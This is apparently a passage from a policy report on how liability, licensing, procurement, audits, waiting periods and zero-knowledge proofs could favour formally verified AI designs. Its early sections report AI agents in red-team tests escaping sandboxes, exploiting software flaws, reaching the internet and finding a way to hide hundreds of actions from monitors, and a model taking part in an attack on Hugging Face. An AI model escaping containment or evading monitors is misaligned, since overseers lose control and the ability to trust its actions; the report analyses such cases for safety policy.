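The evidence supports the market view less for the dangers that most worry Tegmark and Russell. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped after an incident or a bad test result revealed a problem. Customers and courts can punish a company for an accident that people survive and can trace, but not for a catastrophe that comes without a smaller accident first. The pauses of known length were also short. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, about a quarter of the 13 weeks in the verification example.

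### Delay or a different design

None of these developers paused to carry out a proof, but some of their changes make proof more useful. During the September pause, OpenAI cut its training systems off from the internet, a limit that engineers can state exactly and try to prove holds.

OpenAI tested the new barriers by having teams of AI agents try to escape. According to the company's account, quoted in the Tribune, the agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, got out of their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws it knew about. It said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether harder routes exist.

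One flaw was in Brotli, a common tool for compressing data. An attacker could run code on a victim's computer by sending Brotli malicious data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that Brotli's developers had fixed the underlying error in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. Proofs could help here, since AI has already produced a verified version of zlib, a similar tool, but someone would still have to install the verified software.

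In a pilot review, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also found weaknesses, including a method that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the repairs.

Anthropic came closer to proof with a project it originally called "provable inference". Attackers might secretly alter a model after training, so the company wanted a reliable way to show that an output came from a particular set of weights. By October it had a working prototype and was signing all text passed between its internal systems, which had exposed one rare, harmless fault. It now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks there are several ways to get high assurance, and the old name suggested only one. The method is useful protection against sabotage,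 but it can establish only which model produced an output, so output from a model whose original weights are dangerous would still have a valid signature.

A separate Anthropic project tested how extreme security would affect researchers' productivity. In May, Anthropic was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within a year or two. By October, it had run prototypes and planned to move some systems that run its models into isolated environments soon. This change in how the company builds its infrastructure began before the summer's incidents.

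The models did not become easier to verify. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in place of the model it had shelved, was harder to monitor than its predecessor in some tests. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that Astra also reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber risk, and that the company responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters. The seven weeks may still have produced a model that stays within its instructions more reliably.

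### Asking everyone to slow down

Amodei's September essay argued that developers must slow the growth of model capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* lists his three steps. Anthropic would give independent evaluators the same access its employees have. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits, and authoritarian governments would eventually join in. He cited AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face as reasons to slow down.

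Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match it. This is slight evidence that one developer's restraint can make a rival's more likely, as *Against racing to AGI* would predict. But giving evaluators access is a much smaller concession than slowing down, and neither Anthropic nor Altman promised to slow down by a stated amount. Elon Musk endorsed the essay, but thought that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026) supports a policy of this kind, in which developers keep advancing but test each model thoroughly before release, as drug companies do. Such a policy would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened before any release.

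Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei's proposal to slow down came from the company that was winning, just as it prepared to sell shares to the public. If everyone slows down equally, the leader stays in front, so the proposal is weak evidence that Anthropic would give up its position, though this doesn't make the proposal wrong.

In November Amodei published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposes principles for legislation and lists steps Anthropic has taken voluntarily. Thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Amodei also applies the market view to staff instead of customers. He says Anthropic asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies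 then become more interested in adopting it. Thezvi likes the idea but suspects that some candidates just say what will get them hired. He also thinks Anthropic's approach encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the most specific proposal on November 22. He wants developers to agree on a limit to how capable their models may become, and to stay below it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. The limit would be based partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word or part of a word. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* gives some of the results OpenAI published for a fixed sample of its code. On a logarithmic scale where lower is better, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent milestone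 about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability a model gave to the correct continuation rose from about 37 percent with GPT-3.5 to about 47 percent at the recent milestone.

Thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that a limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a serious weakness. The two models were released almost three years apart but had similar perplexity scores, because most of the progress came from later stages of training. Pachocki also wants other measurements but has not settled on them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the proposal doesn't define the safety milestone or specify who would check it.

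Publishing the scores put OpenAI at some disadvantage because, as Pachocki acknowledges, they give competitors a clearer picture of its position. *Racing to the Precipice* models a race in which such knowledge usually increases the danger. The model doesn't include agreements between developers, however, and nobody can enforce a limit on capability without measuring it. For provable safety, the milestone matters more than the limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. If developers needed one before they could advance, a design that people can inspect would become a competitive advantage.

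Hours after Pachocki's post, Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence lab, wrote that society should not accept a "handover" to AI. In September he had joined Zuckerberg in resisting calls for a slowdown. He now wrote that humanity could hardly keep control if AI improved itself without constraint, and that avoiding this loss of control would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that he didn't say whether Meta was on that path.

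Expansión's *No deberíamos aceptar que el control de la sociedad pase a manos* (2026) reports that Wang proposed no specific changes, and that people questioned his statement because he is competing in the same race. On November 23 he defended Meta's record by citing the delay of Muse and Zuckerberg's call for developers to use most of their computing power for serving users rather than for AI that improves itself. Because that call concerns the share of computing power rather than the amount, a company that used 30 percent of its computing for research could double its data centers, and its research with them, and still comply.

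## Which rules, incentives and tools would favour verified designs

Wang did not explain what would take the industry off its "default path". The game with two developers suggests an answer for verification. A developer gained 20 more by skipping verification than by verifying: 30 in extra sales from being first, plus the 10 saved on verification, minus 20 in losses from carelessness.

Verifying becomes the better choice once this sum falls below zero. Courts and insurers can raise the loss, a licensing authority can take away the sales, and a common waiting period can remove the advantage of being first. Better tools can lower the cost of verification, but they also have to make it quicker. If the cost fell from 10 to nothing, a developer would still earn 10 more by skipping verification, because it would still be first.

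### Liability and insurance

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College, found that Intel's Pentium chip sometimes divided wrongly. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374, when the answer is about 1.33382. The chip looked up part of each division in a table, and five of the table's 1,066 entries were missing. Intel calculated that an ordinary user would meet the error once in 27,000 years, and at first replaced chips only for people who could show that they needed accurate division. After a public outcry and IBM's decision to stop shipping computers with the chip, Intel offered a replacement to anyone who asked and took a $475 million charge.

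Intel then put much more effort into proving its arithmetic correct. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine Validation* (Kaivola et al., 2009) describes how Intel's engineers made proof their main method of checking the part of the Core i7 chip that carries out instructions. They gave up the usual large testing campaign for that part. The work took about 20 person-years, roughly as much as the seL4 proof.

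Most of Intel's loss came from replacing chips rather than from lawsuits, but the loss worked as liability is supposed to, because the company that made the mistake paid for it. It helped that users could trace the wrong answers to Intel and that nobody disputes how to divide two numbers. An AI agent's mistakes can be harder to trace, and only some of them violate a requirement that anyone could have written down.

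AI developers face some of the same pressure, as in California's lawsuit against OpenAI. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states had until December 9, 2026 to write into national law, treats software as a product, so its maker can be liable for a defect even if nobody was careless.

Insurance can turn a rare, large loss into a regular premium that depends on a system's design. Suppose a company's AI agents have a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $1 billion breach, and a verified container would cut this to 1 in 1,000. Expected claims fall from $10 million a year to $1 million, so an insurer could take up to $9 million off the annual premium. If verification costs less than the discount, the company saves money even in years without an accident. But insurers need to know the probabilities, and they fear that one faulty model could produce thousands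 of claims at once. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from their policies.

Lawmakers can also reward safer designs by limiting liability. The law firm Pillsbury describes a "certification shield" in an early draft of California's SB 813. According to Plural Policy's summary of that draft, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. A shield like this would favor verified designs if certification required a proof, but it should cover only the kind of failure that the specification addresses. For example, a proof that an agent cannot reach outside computers should not shield its developer when the agent gives someone dangerous medical advice.

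The main objection to relying on liability is that it comes too late for the worst harms. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, Khan (2026) points out that damages do not undo a loss of control or a biological attack. A company also cannot pay more than it owns, so liability for a $10 trillion harm deters it no more than liability for one that would just bankrupt it. Liability can still reduce smaller, survivable failures, and some of the protections it encourages, such as verified limits on what an agent can reach, would also help against larger ones.

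### Licensing

With licensing, a company cannot sell a product until it has shown that the product is safe. Line 14 of the Paris Métro, which opened in 1998, runs without drivers, so the operator, RATP, needed strong evidence that the software would keep trains apart. Behm and colleagues (1999), in *Météor*, explain how the manufacturer, Matra, produced it:

1. Engineers wrote down what the software must guarantee in B, a mathematical language for specifications.
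2. They added detail in stages, and at each stage proved that the more detailed version still met the earlier one. This took about 27,800 small proofs.
3. They translated the final version, about 115,000 lines of B, into 86,000 lines of ordinary code.

Later tests found no bugs in this part of the software. The proofs covered the safety-critical programs but not the whole railway, and a separate technique guarded against hardware faults.

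Since 2011, the main aviation software standard, DO-178C, has had a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. A manufacturer may replace some tests with proofs if it shows that its method is sound and justifies its assumptions. It must still run some tests on the aircraft's real computers. Airbus had already replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs on the A380. The standard doesn't require proofs, but a manufacturer that uses them can save money on testing. The European standard for railway software likewise "highly recommends" formal methods for the most safety-critical programs without requiring them.

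These precedents support a modest form of licensing for AI, in which the regulator demands strong evidence of safety and accepts proof as one form of it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest stating the required level of safety as a *societal risk curve*, which sets a maximum frequency for accidents of each size. For example, the limit might be once in 1,000 years for an accident that kills ten people and once in a million years for one that kills 1,000. The developer would have to show that its system stays below the curve.

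In December 2026, no frontier developer needed a license of this kind in the United States or the European Union. In June, Anthropic had proposed a testing regime, modeled on the US Federal Aviation Administration, that would let the government block or reverse the release of models that failed.

The obvious objection is that nobody can calculate where a frontier model lies on a risk curve. Line 14's engineers knew the track, the trains and the requirement, whereas a chatbot's users can ask for anything. If regulators demand a figure nobody can calculate, developers will supply one that means little. The best response is to license the parts engineers can specify. A regulator could require a proof that a developer's test environment blocks all internet connections, and judge the model itself by tests and a safety case. That would fall well short of what Tegmark and Omohundro want, but it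 would address how agents got out of their test environments in 2026.

### Public purchasing

Governments can create a market for verified designs by buying only those. Line 14 is partly an example, since Matra's customer, RATP, is state-owned. The US Department of Defense tried something similar with computers. Its "Orange Book" of 1983 ranked systems by security, and the highest rank, A1, required a formally verified design. Digital Equipment Corporation spent years building an operating system kernel for that rank, then cancelled it in 1990 because too few customers were likely to buy it. Despite the ranking, government departments could still buy less secure computers with more features.

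The game with two developers shows how large the public share of the market has to be. Suppose governments account for 20 of the 100 and accept only verified models, while other customers still favor whoever is first. These are the first developer's payoffs:

| First developer's choice | Rival verifies | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | 50 − 10 = 40 | 20 + 16 − 10 = 26 |
| Skip | 64 − 20 = 44 | 40 − 20 = 20 |

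Each developer now does best by doing the opposite of its rival, so one verifies and serves the government while the other skips verification and sells to everybody else. Both verify only if the public share exceeds 25. A smaller share could still pay for the first specifications and tools, much as DARPA paid for the verified helicopter software. Other customers could then use those specifications and tools cheaply.

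Khan counts a "procurement gate" among the requirements in OpenAI's proposal, but notes that it depends on evaluation methods that don't yet exist. A government could start sooner with components that engineers already know how to verify, such as cryptographic libraries and the kernels that separate one program from another. This would limit its choice of products, so officials would be tempted to grant exceptions, as they did with secure computers. Narrow requirements with few exceptions would do more to encourage verified designs than ambitious ones that officials routinely waive.

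### Outside audits

An audit changes a developer's payoffs only if the result has consequences. It raises the chance that someone notices a skipped precaution, and therefore the chance of a fine, a lawsuit or a lost contract.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois passed the first American law to require independent audits of large AI developers. From 2028, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must hire an auditor every year. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents. The audit covers whether the developer has complied with the law and followed its own safety framework, but not whether that framework is good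 enough, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

California chose a voluntary system. CIO Dive reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills in September. SB 813 sets up independent verification organizations to assess AI models, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The state has until January 2028 to certify the verification organizations. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which sponsored SB 813, calls it the first law of its kind in the country.

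Auditors can't easily be independent when they need so much from the companies they examine. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of computing on OpenAI's models. OpenAI provided the computing for free, and METR used a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. An investigator without the company's help could not easily have afforded that much computing, though this doesn't mean METR's findings were wrong.

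Khan asks whether private auditors are needed. Governments usually rely on them when officials have too many assessments to do, but there are only about five frontier developers. Government assessors could start sooner, would not depend on fees from the companies, and could use classified information. Governments would still have to hire people who had worked at those companies, so Khan wants rules against conflicts of interest.

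Proofs would make part of an auditor's job easier. Anyone can rerun a proof checker, so it matters less who paid for the first check. The auditor could then concentrate on whether the specification is adequate and whether the system in use is the one the proof covers. Answering those questions still takes skill and access, so proofs would reduce concerns about an auditor's independence but not remove them.

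### What current law requires

None of the main laws requires a proof or a quantitative safety guarantee. The table shows where they stood in December 2026. Most of the American details come from Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), which compares the three state laws.

| Rule | Status | Main duties of the largest developers | Proof or quantitative guarantee? |
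|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Test models, including with adversarial methods; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; protect models from attack | No |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish reports on new models; report critical incidents within 15 days | No |
| California SB 813 | Takes effect in January 2027 | None, because assessment is voluntary | No |
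| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53, but with 72 hours to report incidents; register with the state | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Registration from January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary; signed in September 2026 | Internal controls, an internal oversight team, an outside evaluator and a board committee | No |

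The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring numbers. Its rules for high-risk uses, which do not yet apply, will require makers to declare how accurate their systems are, though this figure is a measurement rather than a guarantee. Developers of general-purpose models who sign an official Code of Practice agree to estimate systemic risks, but their estimates may be qualitative. The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model, a power American regulators lack.

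The penalties differ greatly too. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for the smallest company covered by the audit rule, the first fine is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum for developers of general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide revenue or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion in the EU, but at most $3 million for a repeat violation in Illinois. In the game, a fine matters only if it is large compared with what a developer gains by being first, and $3 million would hardly affect a company of that size.

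The state laws could still accommodate proof without new legislation. The Illinois law requires a developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. If a standards body adopted verified limits on what agents can reach, each large developer would have to explain how it was dealing with that standard. In New York, the Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It might use that power to ask for stronger evidence, though the legislature has so far emphasized disclosure. Davis Polk (2026), another law firm, summarizes the main duties as filing disclosures, publishing risk management documents and reporting incidents.

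The White House accord, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on September 29, is the weakest of these arrangements. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page of voluntary commitments, which the president called "self-policing". The companies agreed to prevent their models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems. This commitment is one of the easier ones to turn into a specification, at least for a list of known systems. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document names no common auditor or single testing method, and leaves the companies to develop standards together. A new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by about the start of February 2027.

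### An evaluator that cannot block release

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for a federal law would go further than the accord. Developers would have to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, evaluate the most capable models before their public release. CAISI could recommend changes but could not stop a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

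Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organization, argues that this would make the evaluation nearly advisory. The rule would also be weakest when CAISI had the most models to evaluate. Suppose CAISI has two teams, each evaluation takes a team 30 days, and the deadline is 60 days. The teams can then evaluate four models before the deadline. If five developers each submit a model in the same week, the fifth model can go on sale before CAISI has examined it. Developers often release models close together, so this could easily happen. Khan suggests that a missed deadline should instead lead to a limited extension. The fifth model would then wait another 30 days.

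OpenAI's version has a good argument in its favour. A government that can block a release can do so for political reasons, and an understaffed agency could delay useful products for months. Khan accepts that keeping a single government censor out of the process has value. But publishing CAISI's warning would not prevent a catastrophe if the developer ignored it. Limiting the power to block to the most severe risks, with a right of appeal, would address much of the concern about censorship.

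Proofs would help with the shortage of evaluators, because developers would do the slow work of finding the proofs and evaluators could check them quickly. CAISI would still have to read the specifications, which could take weeks, but it could reuse its review for every model that ran in the same verified container.

The order in which Congress acts also matters. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress could remove the state laws quickly, while CAISI might need years to develop its methods. Developers would then be free of the old rules before anyone could enforce the new ones.

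### Waiting together

A waiting period for every developer changes their incentives more than any reduction in the cost of verification. If no developer may release a model until a fixed time has passed, a developer no longer gains 30 in sales by skipping verification. It would save 10 but lose 20, so it would be better off verifying. Nobody would have to demand a proof, because the rule would remove the main reason not to produce one.

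Such a rule needs enforcement, since a developer that released early would still gain 20. If inspectors caught half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 40. Public releases would be easy to see, but the rule might also have to cover sales to selected customers and use inside the company, where inspectors would need access.

States have made comparable agreements. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer and restricted trade in them with countries that had not joined, so a country that stayed out lost customers. For AI, Amodei and Pachocki have proposed slowing down or limiting capabilities, but as of December 2026 no agreement set a common period for verification. Rival developers that privately agreed on such a period might break competition law, but governments could solve this problem by imposing the period themselves. OpenAI's proposed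 CAISI evaluation could provide this period if the law set a minimum time before release as well as a maximum.

A waiting period, like other limits on release, would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened during a test. To prevent such an attack, developers would have to verify the test environment before putting a new model into it. The Illinois law will at least require large developers to send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

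### Specifications that companies can share

Companies have little reason to pay for specifications that their rivals can use. Suppose a library of specifications for AI containers costs $10 million to write and would save each of five developers $4 million. Together they would save $20 million, but any one of them would lose $6 million by writing it alone. Governments or an industry group could pay instead. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked public-private partnerships as the sixth most important priority for AI security, partly because they could fund protections that no single company could achieve.

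Gekker and colleagues suggest several pieces of infrastructure that such a library could cover:

- Verified networks inside a data center, with proofs of which computers can exchange information. Inspecting all the traffic is easier when the developer owns the data center and has no outside customers whose privacy it must protect.
- Limits on how fast AI agents can pass information to each other when they share computers.
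- Records of what agents did, with a proof that the records are complete and that nobody has altered them. Auditors could then rely on the records without trusting the company.
- Tools that prove a rewritten program behaves exactly like the original. An AI could then speed up a developer's software without introducing new security holes.

Gekker and colleagues warn that such tools must not get in the way of useful work. A mistake in a public library would expose every user, as it would in a shared world model, but many people can look for it, and one correction fixes it for everyone.

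### Proofs that travel without secrets

In an update of Dalrymple's proposal, Ammann points out that a proof is useful only to the extent that people are willing to act on it. A regulator in one country has to be able to accept a proof from a company in another. But the company may refuse to send it, because a proof about a program usually reveals a great deal about the program.

A *zero-knowledge proof* gets around this. It convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. The classic example is a map that a company has colored with three colors so that no two neighboring regions match. The company wants to convince a regulator of this without showing the coloring:

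1. The company swaps the three colors at random, so that all the red regions might become blue, for example. It then locks each region's color in a separate digital envelope.
2. The regulator chooses two neighboring regions.
3. The company opens those two envelopes. The regulator sees two different colors but learns nothing about the rest of the map.
4. They repeat this many times, with a new random swap each time.

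If the map has 100 borders and the company is lying, at least one border has the same color on both sides, so each round has at least a 1 in 100 chance of exposing the lie. The company's chance of going undetected for 1,000 rounds is at most 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000.

Computer scientists can turn the question "does a proof of this length exist?" into a map of this kind, so in principle the method works for proofs about software. Practical versions use other mathematics and don't need a conversation. Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh built one for Lean, described in *zkPi* (2024). With a limit of four and a half minutes per theorem, it could handle 58 percent of the theorems in Lean's standard library but only 14 percent of those in Mathlib. Proofs about a whole operating system are much longer, so zkPi remains a research tool.

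The regulator must be able to read the specification, even if the program and its proof stay secret. It also needs evidence that the company is running the program the proof covers. Anthropic's signed outputs address a similar problem for models, and secure hardware could do the same for other software. Ammann lists this link between a proof and the actual system among the problems that need more research.

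### What a proof mandate could get wrong

A law that required only "a proof of safety" would reward developers for proving the easiest specification. A developer could prove that its software never writes outside its own memory, attach the certificate and release a model that helps people make weapons. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety cases developed under regulation that sets goals and leaves companies to argue how they have met them. They object to turning such arguments into rigid standards. A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring a safety case and accepting proofs as evidence within it. The developer would then have to explain why the property it had proved mattered. For a few well-understood properties, such as a test environment's isolation from the internet, a fixed requirement would be simpler and harder to evade.

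Public specifications would also let outsiders object to weak ones. But changing a binding rule takes time, because American agencies normally have to publish a proposal, consider comments and give reasons. Khan regards these steps as protection against companies that want to shape the rules, but developers can release several new models before an agency completes the steps. Requirements for the container would need to change less often.

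A mandate could also protect the largest companies from competition. If verification costs $20 million, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion a year, but 20 percent for one that earns $100 million. The state laws reduce this problem by applying their heaviest duties only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Khan replies that a growing company would still face the full cost once it crossed such a threshold. Free specifications and verified components would reduce the cost for everyone and help small companies most, but they would not help much if the law required proofs that only the richest developers could find.

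The hardest objection is that American developers could lose their lead while they wait for verification if they have to verify each model and Chinese developers do not. A country can apply its rules to every model sold there, including those from foreign companies. This works less well against a foreign army or a company that sells only at home, and it does nothing about openly released models that people can download. Requirements for containers are easier to defend because they delay new models much less. They may even help in a race, since they make it harder for foreign spies to steal a model. Requiring proof about each new model would put a country at a disadvantage until the leading countries agreed to do the same or verification became much faster.

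### What each change would need

| Change | Position in December 2026 | What it would need in order to bind |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Lawsuits under way; EU product law extended to software | Damages that exceed the gain from being first; a way to trace harm to its cause; a shield no wider than the specification |
| Insurance | Insurers wary of AI claims | Compulsory cover, and enough data to price verified designs differently |
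| Licensing | Proposed by Anthropic for the United States | An authority that can block release; exact requirements for containers; credit for proofs in place of some tests |
| Public purchasing | Proposed by OpenAI, without agreed methods | A large share of the market, and few exceptions |
| Outside audits | Compulsory in Illinois from 2028; voluntary in California | Auditors who do not depend on the developer; a minimum standard for what they audit; penalties that matter to a large company |
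| A common waiting period | No agreement | A fixed minimum time, inspection of internal use, and the main foreign rivals |
| Shared specifications and verified infrastructure | Early projects | Public or joint funding, and buyers or regulators who require their use |
| Portable certificates | Research tools | Methods that work for large programs; a secure link between the proof and the running system; regulators who accept them |
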